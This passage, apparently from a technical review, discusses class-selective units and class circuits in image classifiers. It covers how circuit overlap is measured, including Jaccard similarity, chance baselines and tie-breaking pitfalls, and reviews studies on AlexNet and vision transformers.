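Neither group could tell whether networks need selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on the unit, and that it can miss an important property that several units share, as b1 and b2 do. They therefore changed the training, using the loss

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index

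Since training reduces the loss, a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained 20 copies of the network at each value of α.

Networks did well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25% in ResNet-18.

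These results undermine the idea that good classification requires selective units, but they don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings, because a network trained under the penalty can learn another way to recognise bedrooms. An ordinary network that relies on its bed unit still stops recognising many bedrooms when that unit is removed.

### What later tests found

It is puzzling that ordinary training produces so many selective units if networks can manage without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start harmed accuracy, but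 the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are mostly left over from a brief period when the network needed them.

Leavitt and Morcos also removed channels cumulatively from the trained networks. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers, but they had removed one unit at a time. Redundancy could explain the difference. Leavitt and Morcos mention a similar pattern in an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues, where selective units seemed unimportant individually but useful as a group.

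Even removing a whole group of selective units doesn't always harm the classes they respond to. Kawamura and colleagues used entropy to find neurons specific to certain kinds of sound. Switching off 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed it only slightly on the others. But when they switched off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the network became better at recognising country and pop. They suggest that the network had relied too heavily on these neurons and so misclassified some country and pop recordings.

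Selectivity is also a poor substitute for measuring circuits. Zhang compared each class's circuit and its most important units in a pruned vision transformer with those in an unpruned one that had received the same additional training. Differences in the units' entropy and discriminability were not clearly related to differences in circuit size.

### Specialized neurons in synthetic data

With photographs, nobody knows in advance which features a class needs, so it is hard to say what a specialized unit should look like. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, avoided this problem by generating data with a known structure. In their first experiment, each input consists of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh is near 1 and the other 24 are near 0. The next 25 vary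 at random, and only one of them affects the correct output in each cluster. In cluster 7, it is the 32nd of the 60 numbers. The last ten are irrelevant. An MLP with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons learns to predict the output, a number rather than a class, without any cluster labels.

A neuron that specializes in cluster 7 should put most of its weight on inputs 7 and 32. For this experiment, the specialization score of neuron j is

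S_j = max_c √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / ‖w‖

where w_i is the neuron's weight on input i, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues count a neuron as specialized if it scores at least 0.9. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 on the right inputs and 2 on one other scores 5/√29 = 0.93, which is enough. If the stray weight were 3, the score would be 0.86.

Weights alone don't show when a neuron fires, so they also compute a monosemanticity score, which is the share of a neuron's activity that occurs in its own cluster:

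M_j = E[h_j² | cluster c] / Σ_r E[h_j² | cluster r]

Here h_j is the neuron's output, E is an average over inputs, and c is the cluster in which the neuron specializes. A neuron equally active in all 25 clusters would score 0.04, and the threshold is ½.

The table covers four networks that differ in how a neuron turns its inputs into an output. ReLU replaces a negative weighted sum of inputs with zero, and GELU is a smoother version of it. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function of this kind and multiplies the result by the other. The table includes only active neurons, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the neurons' total importance.

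| Type of neuron | Active neurons | Specialized, as share of active | Monosemantic, as share of specialized | Both, as share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | about 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | about 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | about 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | about 41% |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the directions of the weights, no neurons reached the specialization threshold, so the shares in the table aren't due to chance. The GELU network shows that a neuron can have specialized weights without firing mainly for its cluster. Input 32 varies in every cluster, so a neuron with a large weight on it will also fire outside cluster 7 unless its other weights prevent it.

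The shares also depend on the data. In a second experiment with 50 clusters, whose relevant directions could overlap, 22% of the active ReLU neurons were specialized, and 99.5% of those were monosemantic. In a third, where three directions mattered in each cluster, 95% of the active ReGLU neurons were specialized, and all of those were monosemantic.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that in a simplified ReLU network with very small starting weights, almost any random start leads each neuron to align with a single cluster early in training. This specialization is useful when clusters need different features. With 10 or 50 clusters, their MLPs made better predictions than a method that learns one set of important directions for all the data.

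Units probably specialize less on photographs than on these data, where each cluster has its own predictive direction. In photographs, alligators and crocodiles share most of their visible features. Neither score involves ablation, so the table doesn't show how many neurons a cluster's predictions depend on.

### Units that mix several features

A unit may respond to something other than a class. *Beyond Routing* (2026) examines an image network made of several expert subnetworks and concludes that the experts are better described by the continuous visual features they respond to than by classes. Such preferences can affect how the network classifies an image. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by how strongly they represent the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. On other Birman photographs, removing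 70% of the channels left the class with a probability of 0.61 when the channels ranked highest for the tail were removed first, compared with 0.83 when channels were removed in random order.

A unit can be a generalist for different reasons. The wheel unit may belong to the circuits for cars and bicycles because both have wheels. Another unit may belong to the circuits for cats and cars because it responds to two unrelated features, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call this second kind of unit polysemantic. Both units have a participation count of 2, but only the wheel unit performs the same function for both of its classes.

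Mixing can also make circuits overlap completely when the classes have no features in common. Suppose feature x means fur and feature y means chrome, and a small network stores them in two units:

u1 = x + y

u2 = x + 2y

The network gives "animal" a score of 2u1 − u2, which equals x, and "machine" a score of u2 − u1, which equals y. It predicts a class when its score reaches 1. On an image with only fur, both units output 1. On an image with only chrome, u1 outputs 1 and u2 outputs 2. If either unit is zero-ablated, the other is not enough for either class. With u1 alone, for example, the animal score is 2 on both images, so the network predicts "animal" for both. Both circuits therefore contain both units, although one class depends only on fur and the other only on chrome. If the nodes were x and y instead of u1 and u2, each circuit would contain one node and the circuits would not overlap.

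Researchers try to recover features like x and y with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that learn to rewrite a layer's outputs as a sum of features from a long list, called a dictionary. Only a few features are active on any one input. *IRIS* (2026) measures how selective vision transformers are for a pattern's orientation, using individual values passed between layers, MLP neurons and dictionary features. It relies mainly on the dictionary features, as the closest available approximation to units with a single meaning.

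In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network might reduce their selectivity penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. Class-specific features may therefore have remained in those layers even though they were no longer visible in single units.

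Dictionary features still don't conclusively identify which parts of a network are specialists. Selectivity and participation count can disagree for features, just as they do for units, and the results also depend on the dictionary. For the same network, a small dictionary might have one wheel feature with a participation count of 2, while a larger dictionary has separate features for car wheels and bicycle wheels, each with a count of 1.

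## Measuring how far two circuits overlap

A participation count describes only one unit, so measuring how much the alligator and revolver circuits overlap requires comparing their full sets of nodes. Several measures do this, and they can give very different values for the same pair. A value is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two unrelated circuits would overlap by chance and how much two circuits for the same class overlap.

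### Four measures

Let A and B be the sets of nodes in two circuits, and |A| the number of nodes in A. Jaccard similarity, which many papers call intersection over union, is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is the share of nodes appearing in either circuit that appear in both. It is 0 if the circuits share no nodes and 1 if they contain the same nodes. Ecologists use the same measure to compare where species live. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) applies it to birds on 28 islands of Vanuatu.

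The overlap coefficient, or intersection over minimum, divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead:

O(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The overlap coefficient is the fraction of the smaller circuit's nodes that are also in the larger one. If all of them are, the coefficient is 1, however many other nodes the larger circuit has.

Directed containment is |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of A's circuit that also belongs to B's. Swapping A and B usually changes the result. This is the relevant measure for finding how much of A's circuit an edit to B's circuit could affect. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two containments.

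The shared core describes overlap across all classes at once. It is the set of nodes found in nearly all class circuits, with the threshold set at 90% in Zhang. A large core means that the classes rely on many of the same nodes.

The table shows the pairwise measures for the toy network under zero ablation. With this ablation, A's circuit consists of g and a, B's of g and one b unit, and C's of g and six c units.

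| Pair | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient | Share of first in second | Share of second in first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| B and C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/7 |

Every pair shares exactly one unit, g, which is also the whole shared core. Jaccard similarity is lower for A and C than for A and B only because C's circuit is bigger. The overlap coefficient ignores C's extra units and is 1/2 for both pairs. The containment of A is the appropriate measure of whether A has units of its own, and Jaccard similarity is appropriate for judging whether A and C use the same units.

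Published overlap figures can be hard to compare because different measures give different values for the same two circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) lists the ten most important attention heads for each of two tasks in the language model GPT2-Large, and five heads appear on both lists. The overlap coefficient is 5/10, or 0.5, but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

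Pairwise similarities don't determine the shared core, which is the set of units that belong to every circuit. If three circuits consist of units x and y, y and z, and x and z, every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, but no unit belongs to all three. If each circuit instead consists of g and one unit that the others lack, every pair still has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, but the shared core is g.

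All four measures count every node equally, however much the decision depends on it. In the toy network, g supplies 2 of the 3 points that A and C each need but is only one of the seven units in C's circuit. A weighted version of Jaccard similarity adds up the smaller of the two contributions for each unit and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For A and C this gives 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2, and the value for A and B is the same. Plain Jaccard similarity is still the usual choice, partly because many searches only determine whether a node is in the circuit.

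### Zero overlap can come from the ablation

Under mean ablation, no circuit in the toy network contains g, so every overlap between classes is 0 by any of these measures, and the shared core is empty. The circuits are disjoint only in the sense that the classes share no varying part. All three classes still need g's constant signal, so deleting everything outside A's circuit would not leave a working detector for A.

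In a trained network, the type of ablation can also change which nodes a circuit contains. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer on ten string-editing tasks, such as copying or reversing a string, and searched for each task's circuit separately with zero and mean ablation. The two circuits for a task were of comparable size but often differed considerably in their nodes, especially for tasks that edit a single string. If one task's circuit is found with zero ablation and another's with mean ablation, their overlap would therefore reflect the difference between methods as well as the difference between tasks.

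The result of mean ablation also depends on which images are averaged. Mondorf and colleagues average over examples of the task itself. If we averaged over class A images in the toy network and tested the circuit only on class A images, unit a would have a mean of 1, its normal value on those images. Ablating it would change nothing, and the empty set would count as a sufficient circuit.

Jaccard similarity is undefined for two empty circuits because it would be 0 divided by 0. Li and Subramani leave such pairs out of their averages, whereas Chung and colleagues assign them the value expected by chance. A study could also count them as identical, with a similarity of 1, or as disjoint, with a similarity of 0. In a model with many empty circuits, the average could depend mostly on this choice.

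### The chance level

Two circuits overlap to some extent even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each node belongs to each circuit with probability p, independently of everything else. A node is then in both circuits with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected Jaccard similarity is the ratio of the two:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The Jaccard similarity expected by chance is 0.03 for circuits that keep 5% of the network, 0.08 for those that keep 15%, and 0.33 for those that keep 50%. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore more than ten times the chance level at 5% but slightly below it at 50%.

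Chung and colleagues prove that the Jaccard similarity expected by chance between two sets with densities p and q is pq/(p + q − pq). They also propose a centred coefficient, which subtracts this expected value from the observed similarity. It is positive when two sets share more than chance would produce and negative when they share less.

The chance level of directed containment is even easier to calculate. If B's circuit contains 5% of the network, it should contain about 5% of any unrelated circuit. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses this baseline for circuits that each contain 5% of a language model's parameters. Circuits for different datasets contained between 13% and 18% of one another. For circuits of equal size, that corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.07 to 0.10. Both measures are about three times their chance levels or more, but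 a reader who saw only the Jaccard figures might think the circuits barely overlapped.

The overlap coefficient's chance level is the density of the larger circuit. In the toy network, A's overlap coefficient is 1/2 with both B and C, but the chance levels differ. B's circuit holds 2 of the 12 units, so two units picked at random have an expected containment of 1/6 in it, and A's 1/2 is well above that. C's circuit holds 7 of the 12 units, so the expected containment is 7/12, and A's 1/2 is slightly below that.

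A difference in size also limits how high Jaccard similarity can go. It is highest when the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. The intersection is then the smaller circuit and the union is the larger one, so the maximum is the smaller size divided by the larger, which is 2/7 for A and C in the toy network. Mondorf and colleagues found a circuit for copying a string that kept about 13% of the neuron outputs, and one for swapping the order of two strings that kept 39%. Their Jaccard similarity couldn't exceed about 0.34 even if the swapping circuit contained the whole copying circuit, and by chance it would be about 0.11. Jaccard similarity alone wouldn't show such nesting, so Mondorf and colleagues also report the overlap coefficient. Using both measures, they conclude that the copying circuit is largely embedded in the others.

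The size of the overlap beyond chance matters more than its p-value, because in a large network even an unimportant excess can easily be statistically significant. With 74,160 nodes and a density of 15%, the Jaccard similarity of two random circuits would nearly always fall within 0.004 of 0.081. A value of 0.09 would therefore be significant, even though the circuits would share only about 10% more nodes than random ones.

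The size of the shared core also has to be compared with chance. If each node had a 15% chance of belonging to each of 100 class circuits, practically none would appear in 90 of them. But real circuits don't spread their nodes evenly, so Zhang drew random circuits with the same number of nodes as the real ones at each location in the network, such as the output of a given block's attention layer. Their core was 0.19% of the nodes, or about 140. A random core that large can arise only if the class circuits keep almost all the nodes at some locations, so that nearly every node there appears in nearly every circuit. The real core was about 14 times as large, so the number of nodes the circuits keep at each location doesn't explain most of it.

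Because larger circuits tend to have a larger core, Zhang divides the core's size by the average circuit size before comparing models. In the toy network this ratio is 1 divided by 11/3, or 0.27. Zhang also takes the average Jaccard similarity between classes in the same semantic group and subtracts the average between classes in different groups. If circuits in the two sets of pairs have similar sizes, this subtraction removes the overlap expected by chance and the overlap from any core shared by all classes, leaving the extra overlap between related classes.

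### Layers and class scores

A single overlap figure for a whole network can hide opposite results in different layers. For example, a made-up network might have a small early layer and a large late one, with two circuits that keep the same number of nodes in each layer.

| Layer | Nodes | Kept by each circuit | Kept by both | Jaccard | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
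| Late | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 1,200 | 400 | 110 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two circuits share most of their early nodes but very few of their late ones, so the combined overlap figure is close to chance and makes them look unrelated. This pattern would make sense in an image classifier where two classes rely on the same edges and textures but combine them differently.

The overall Jaccard similarity also depends mostly on the layers and node types that have the most nodes. In Zhang's vision transformer, about half of the 74,160 nodes are MLP neurons, while the queries, keys and values of all attention heads make up only 432. Two class circuits could therefore use the same heads or completely different ones with almost no effect on their overall similarity.

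*The Validation Gap* (2025) applies the same principle to positions in a text. It compares language models' circuits for doing arithmetic with their circuits for checking it. Each edge in these circuits belongs to a particular word or symbol of the prompt, and the paper computes intersections and unions separately for each position.

For the same reason, a random baseline should match each circuit's number of nodes in every layer. Suppose two circuits each contain a random half of the nodes in the same layer and none in a second layer of equal size. Their overall density is 25%, for which the formula gives a chance level of 0.14, but their expected Jaccard similarity is 0.33 because all their nodes are in the same layer.

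Comparing edges is also a problem in classifiers, because an edge into A's score can't also lead into B's score. These final edges never overlap between classes, whatever the network has learned, which is why A and B share no edges in the toy network.

Suppose each unit in the toy network also has one edge coming in from the image. A's circuit then has four edges: image to g, image to a, g to A's score and a to A's score. B's circuit has the corresponding four for g and b1. They have one edge in common out of seven, a Jaccard similarity of 1/7. Without the final edges, they have one in common out of three, which is the same 1/3 as for nodes. The more of a circuit's edges lead directly to a class score, the more they drag the figure down. It is therefore better to count them separately. (If the graph treats the scores of all classes as a single output node, edges into it can overlap again,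 so papers need to say which kind of graph they use.)

Edges can also overlap less than nodes because two circuits may use the same unit but connect it differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measures both node and edge overlap for language-model tasks. Unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap of only 0.05 to 0.15, much lower than their node overlap, while closely related tasks reached about 0.4. An edge overlap of 0.05 is about the chance level if each circuit keeps 10% of the edges, but five times the chance level if each keeps 2%.

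### Comparing a class with itself

The overlap expected by chance is a lower reference point. An upper reference point of 1, the Jaccard similarity of a circuit with itself, may be too high because a class can have more than one circuit. In the toy network, B's two minimal circuits differ only in their b unit, but their Jaccard similarity is 1/3, the same as that between A and B.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard under zero ablation | Jaccard under mean ablation |
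|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and B's other circuit | 1/3 | 0 |
| C and another of C's circuits | 5/9 or 3/4 | 1/4, 3/7 or 2/3 |

Classes A and B mostly use different parts, but the similarity of 1/3 between their circuits can't show this, because comparing two circuits for B can give the same figure. Under mean ablation, even two circuits for one class can be disjoint. The overlap between A and C is more informative. Under zero ablation, their Jaccard similarity is 1/8, while any two circuits for C have a similarity of at least 5/9, so the choice among C's circuits can't explain the low overlap.

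In the toy network, listing every minimal circuit settles the question for A and B, because none of A's circuits contains a b unit and none of B's contains an a unit. A real network has far too many possible circuits to list, so researchers need a sample of circuits for the same class. The average overlap between these circuits is the same-class baseline. A Jaccard similarity of 0.3 between two classes is strong evidence of separate circuits if the baseline is 0.9. If the baseline is 0.35, the circuits of the two classes may differ hardly more than circuits found by two searches for one class.

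The simplest way to get such a sample is to repeat the search with a different random seed, but this may not be enough. Mondorf and colleagues searched for one task's circuit five times with different seeds and got identical circuits each time, a Jaccard similarity of 1. This shows that their search is reliable, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that would work just as well. In the toy network, a search that tests b1 before b2 will always ablate b1 and keep b2, so repeating it won't reveal that b1 would have worked just as well. A better baseline also varies the images, the order in which the search tests nodes or the starting values of the mask.

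### When the same circuits give high and low overlap

The rule for picking nodes can matter more than any of this. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports either high or very low overlap for the same pair of models, depending on what the researchers compared and how they broke ties.

Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Some tasks need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules stay fixed, so a difference between circuits can't come from a change in the task.

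Sheng and Fu mainly compared two separately trained models, a dense one and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, both after further training by reinforcement learning. For each task, they extracted circuits from both models and compared them in two ways.

For the structural comparison, Sheng and Fu grouped connections that were in the same layer, linked the same types of component and had the same relation to the circuits for single-rule tasks. They added up the scores of the connections in each group and calculated the Jaccard similarity between the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. For the other comparison, they counted how many of the circuit's connections passed through each attention head and compared the ten heads with the highest counts.

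On problems that both models solved, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.163 for the groups of connections and 0.666 for the heads. This difference may not mean that the two models use largely the same heads but connect them differently.

That conclusion would be wrong because many heads had the same count, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If a hundred heads tie for ten places, this rule picks the ten lowest-numbered heads in both models, so the overlap is perfect whatever the models do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random and left the circuits and counts unchanged, the head overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. On a second set of problems, which the models narrowly failed, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

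Comparing the original figure with chance wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Sheng and Fu also drew random sets of ten from all the heads that had made any top-ten list, and these sets had an average overlap of 0.199, so 0.666 looked highly significant (p < 0.001). This baseline can show that the two lists resemble each other, but not whether the resemblance comes from the networks or from the way the program sorts heads.

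Sheng and Fu checked the heads again, using models from a different training run and a score that produced no ties at the cutoff. The average overlap was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for heads picked at random. The observed overlap amounts to one shared head in one of the nine tasks.

Whether the structural overlap exceeded chance also depended on the choice of random baseline. The observed Jaccard similarity was 0.163, while picking groups of connections with equal probability gave an average of 0.126. But some groups have high scores in both models. When Sheng and Fu made high-scoring groups more likely to be picked, the baseline rose to 0.155, and the observed value was no longer distinguishable from chance. A model with 90% of its weights at zero had almost the same overlap with the dense model, 0.167, but the baseline was only 0.109, so the overlap exceeded chance by more.

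The same problem affected repeated searches in one model. Two searches with different seeds gave a structural overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline in the sparse model was already 0.75 to 0.77 because there were few groups to choose from. For example, picking ten items twice from a list of twelve gives an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.71. The order of the groups was more informative. On a scale where identical rankings score 1, the repeated searches scored 0.86 to 0.88 and random rankings scored about 0.4.

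These figures don't show how much the circuits of two classes overlap. Sheng and Fu compared different networks on the same task, and there is no reason for head 5 in one network to do the same job as head 5 in a separately trained one. In a single classifier, the alligator and revolver circuits are drawn from the same heads, so a shared head is the same component in both. But ties can cause the same error here too. In the toy network, B's two units have equal scores, and a rule that always takes the lower-numbered unit would pick b1 every time, making B's circuit look more reproducible than it is. If many units are tied for two unrelated classes, the same rule would give both classes the same units.

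### What to report with an overlap figure

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state, among other things, how they extracted the circuit, how they broke ties and which random baseline they used. An overlap figure for two class circuits needs:

- the measure, including its direction if it has one, and the density of both circuits;
- whether it counts nodes or edges, and what it does with edges into the class scores;
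- the type of ablation, the images behind any mean values, and the circuits' fidelity;
- the rule for selecting nodes, breaking ties and handling empty circuits;
- the overlap in each layer;
- the chance level for random circuits with the same number of nodes or edges in each layer;
- the overlap between different circuits for the same class.

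## How much class circuits overlap in trained image classifiers

Studies of class circuits in trained image classifiers report only some of these details, so their overlap figures take some work to interpret. The largest set of circuits comes from AlexNet, where researchers at Harvard found one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They described the results in two poster abstracts and a short conference paper, which leave out much of the detail.

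### A thousand circuits in AlexNet

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, use AlexNet as a stand-in for the brain's visual system, whose connections nobody can yet trace completely. In AlexNet, they can check whether every connection helps to recognise every kind of object, as some theories of vision hold, or whether some parts serve only one kind, as others hold.

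For each class, Andrade and Konkle scored every connection by activation times gradient, averaged over images. Four images per class were enough for a stable ranking. They then set the lowest-scoring connections to zero, first in the three fully connected layers at the end of the network and then in the five convolutional layers before them. In each group, they stopped when the circuit's accuracy fell below a threshold.

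They measure this accuracy by running the full network as usual but taking the logit of class c from the pruned circuit. Circuit substitution accuracy is the share of class c images that the network then labels c, minus the share of other images that it wrongly labels c. Pruning can shift the logit up or down on every image, so they also fit one constant to correct for this. Because the other 999 logits come from the full network, an alligator circuit doesn't need the parts that recognise crocodiles, even though the network needs them to tell the two apart.

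The poster *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reports that the median circuit needs only 5.0% of AlexNet's connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. The circuits in Andrade and Konkle's conference paper are much larger. They had an average accuracy of 47.5% on new images, compared with 52.3% for the full network, and an average "sparsity" of 45.3%. The paper doesn't define sparsity, but it must mean the share of connections removed, because Andrade and Konkle increased it step by step until accuracy fell too far. The average circuit then kept 54.7% of the connections, about eleven times the median in the poster.

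The accuracy requirements were similar, and neither text explains the gap. The 5.0% figure is the better guide to how little of the network a class needs, provided that the score is a good test of the circuit. A search that ends with a large circuit may have stopped before finding a smaller one.

There is some reason to doubt that it is. As Andrade and colleagues removed connections, the circuit's score at first rose, and at the peak the median circuit kept 13.3% of the connections and scored 188% of the full network's value. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to resolve competition between interfering pathways, and that a circuit for one class avoids this competition. The formula for scoring connections may also contribute. Connections that lower the class's logit get negative scores, and the conference paper doesn't mention taking absolute values, so these connections would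 be removed first. The circuit would then lose much of what normally prevents false alarms, as class A does in the extended toy network if unit s is missing.

The score would hardly register such false alarms. Suppose the test set has 20 images of each of 1,000 classes, and the full network recognises 10 of the 20 goldfinches and mistakes 10 other images for goldfinches. Its score is 10/20 − 10/19,980, or almost exactly 0.50. A circuit that recognises 19 goldfinches but mistakes 1,000 other images for goldfinches scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is 180% of the full network's value. Yet 98% of its goldfinch answers are wrong. Its κ with the full network on these images would be about 0.04, even if it also flagged every image that the full network flags. (This assumes that the false alarms count as a share of all other images, as the description suggests.)

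Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, changed the method to prune positive and negative connections separately, which keeps the two in balance. The new method also sets how much to prune in each layer by estimating the added harm of pruning it further. The resulting circuits kept 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. That gain is much closer to what one would expect from a circuit that reproduces the network's decisions, and it fits the idea that missing inhibition caused much of the earlier circuits' surplus accuracy.

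### Where the AlexNet circuits overlap

The 6% is an average over very different layers. Circuits kept about 93% of the weights in layer 1 and 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer. More than half of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights are in layer 6 and fewer than 40,000 are in layer 1, so a figure for the whole network is almost no guide to the early layers.

In layer 1, the overlap follows from the size of the circuits. Two circuits that each keep 93% of a layer must share at least 86% of its weights, and their Jaccard similarity would be 0.87 by chance. The classes may all need the same simple filters for edges and colours, or the method may have pruned little there because a convolutional weight acts at every position in the image, so removing one is likely to do more harm than removing one of the many millions in layer 6.

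Andrade and colleagues found that the median connection in layer 6 belongs to only 3 of the 1,000 circuits, but some connections are shared by many more. If each circuit keeps 5.2% of the connections, the average connection belongs to 52 circuits. At least half of the connections belong to 3 or fewer, so the other half must average at least 101. If each circuit's connections were chosen at random, nearly all connections would belong to between 30 and 75 circuits.

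Layer 6 therefore has many specialists and some connections that serve many classes, but the two figures don't determine how much a typical pair of circuits overlaps. The table shows three made-up versions of the layer, all with an average count of 52 and circuits of equal size.

| How the connections are distributed | Median count | Jaccard similarity of two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | about 0.03 |
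| Just over half in 3 circuits, the others in about 101 | 3 | about 0.05 |
| 4.9% in all 1,000 circuits, the others in 3 | 3 | about 0.90 |

The last two rows both match the published figures, but the circuits have little in common in one row and are nearly identical in the other. Determining which row is closer to AlexNet would require the whole distribution of counts, or at least the number of connections that serve several hundred classes.

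Andrade and colleagues also compared the combined circuits of animate classes with those of inanimate classes. The two groups' circuits grew more separate through the early convolutional layers, and many connections in the later fully connected layers served almost exclusively one group. Some of this separation would occur by chance, because a connection that serves only one class always falls within one group. About 40% of ImageNet's classes are animals, so a connection that served three random classes would have a 28% chance of serving only animals or only other things. The result would be more convincing for connections that serve dozens of classes, because such a division would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

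The 2025 poster reports that overlap between whole circuits ranges from below 1% to above 99%, but doesn't name the measure. These are the extremes of nearly half a million pairs, so it is hard to infer a typical pair's overlap from them. Circuit size could account for much of the range. Two circuits that each contain almost the whole network will share almost everything. If each contains only 5.0% of the network, the Jaccard similarity expected by chance is 0.026, and it is lower for smaller circuits.

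Andrade and Konkle measure overlap using Jaccard similarity and show its distribution over all pairs of classes. Some pairs have clearly distinct circuits, but most have highly similar ones. However, these are the larger circuits, and two circuits that each keep 54.7% of the connections would have a similarity of 0.38 by chance.

### Edges in two vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues call their search method Vi-CD, for visual circuit discovery. An ordinary edge graph for a transformer is too large for a search that tests edges one at a time, so they let all the attention heads in a layer share one input, which leaves about 2,000 edges in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They searched for circuits in ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and in OpenCLIP, using 128 correctly classified images per class.

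Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in ViT-B that classified images of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. The best of the faster methods they tried, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. They measured accuracy only on images of the circuit's own class, so they didn't test for false positives on other classes. It is also unclear how many classes these results cover, because the main text refers to every ImageNet class but the appendix lists search settings for 20, nine of which are dog breeds.

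Measured by Jaccard similarity, OpenCLIP's circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped much more with its circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. Charts show these similarities, but no average is given for related or unrelated pairs.

They also measured how similar circuits for the same class are, a baseline that the AlexNet studies lack. For each class they repeated the search 20 times with different samples of images, and two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. This was distinctly higher than the similarity between circuits for different classes, so the circuits do reflect the class. Same-class similarity rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128, so at least part of the disagreement between searches comes from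 the choice of images. Edges that start at attention heads were the least consistent across searches.

The appendix also reports that 34.5% of "all edges" appear in at least 90% of the searches for a class. "All edges" more likely means the edges that appeared in at least one search than every edge in the model. If it meant every edge in the model, the circuits for a class would contain at least 31% of those edges on average, which is hard to reconcile with circuits of under 10%. Those smaller circuits come from ViT-B, though, and the appendix pools its classes without naming the model.

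Żukowska and colleagues then compared only the edges that appeared in every search for a class. Dog breeds again shared many more of these edges with each other than with unrelated classes. This method excludes edges that one search happened to pick and another didn't, but it also excludes interchangeable parts that a class really uses. In the toy network, if repeated searches chose different b and c units, g would be the only unit found every time for both class B and class C. The two sets would then have a Jaccard similarity of 1, although single circuits for B and C have a similarity of 1/8.

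Another experiment merged the circuits of two classes and tested whether the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. Żukowska and colleagues take the results as a sign that the model's computation divides into separable mechanisms. But two circuits that share nearly all their edges could also pass this test when merged, so it doesn't distinguish separable mechanisms from heavy sharing.

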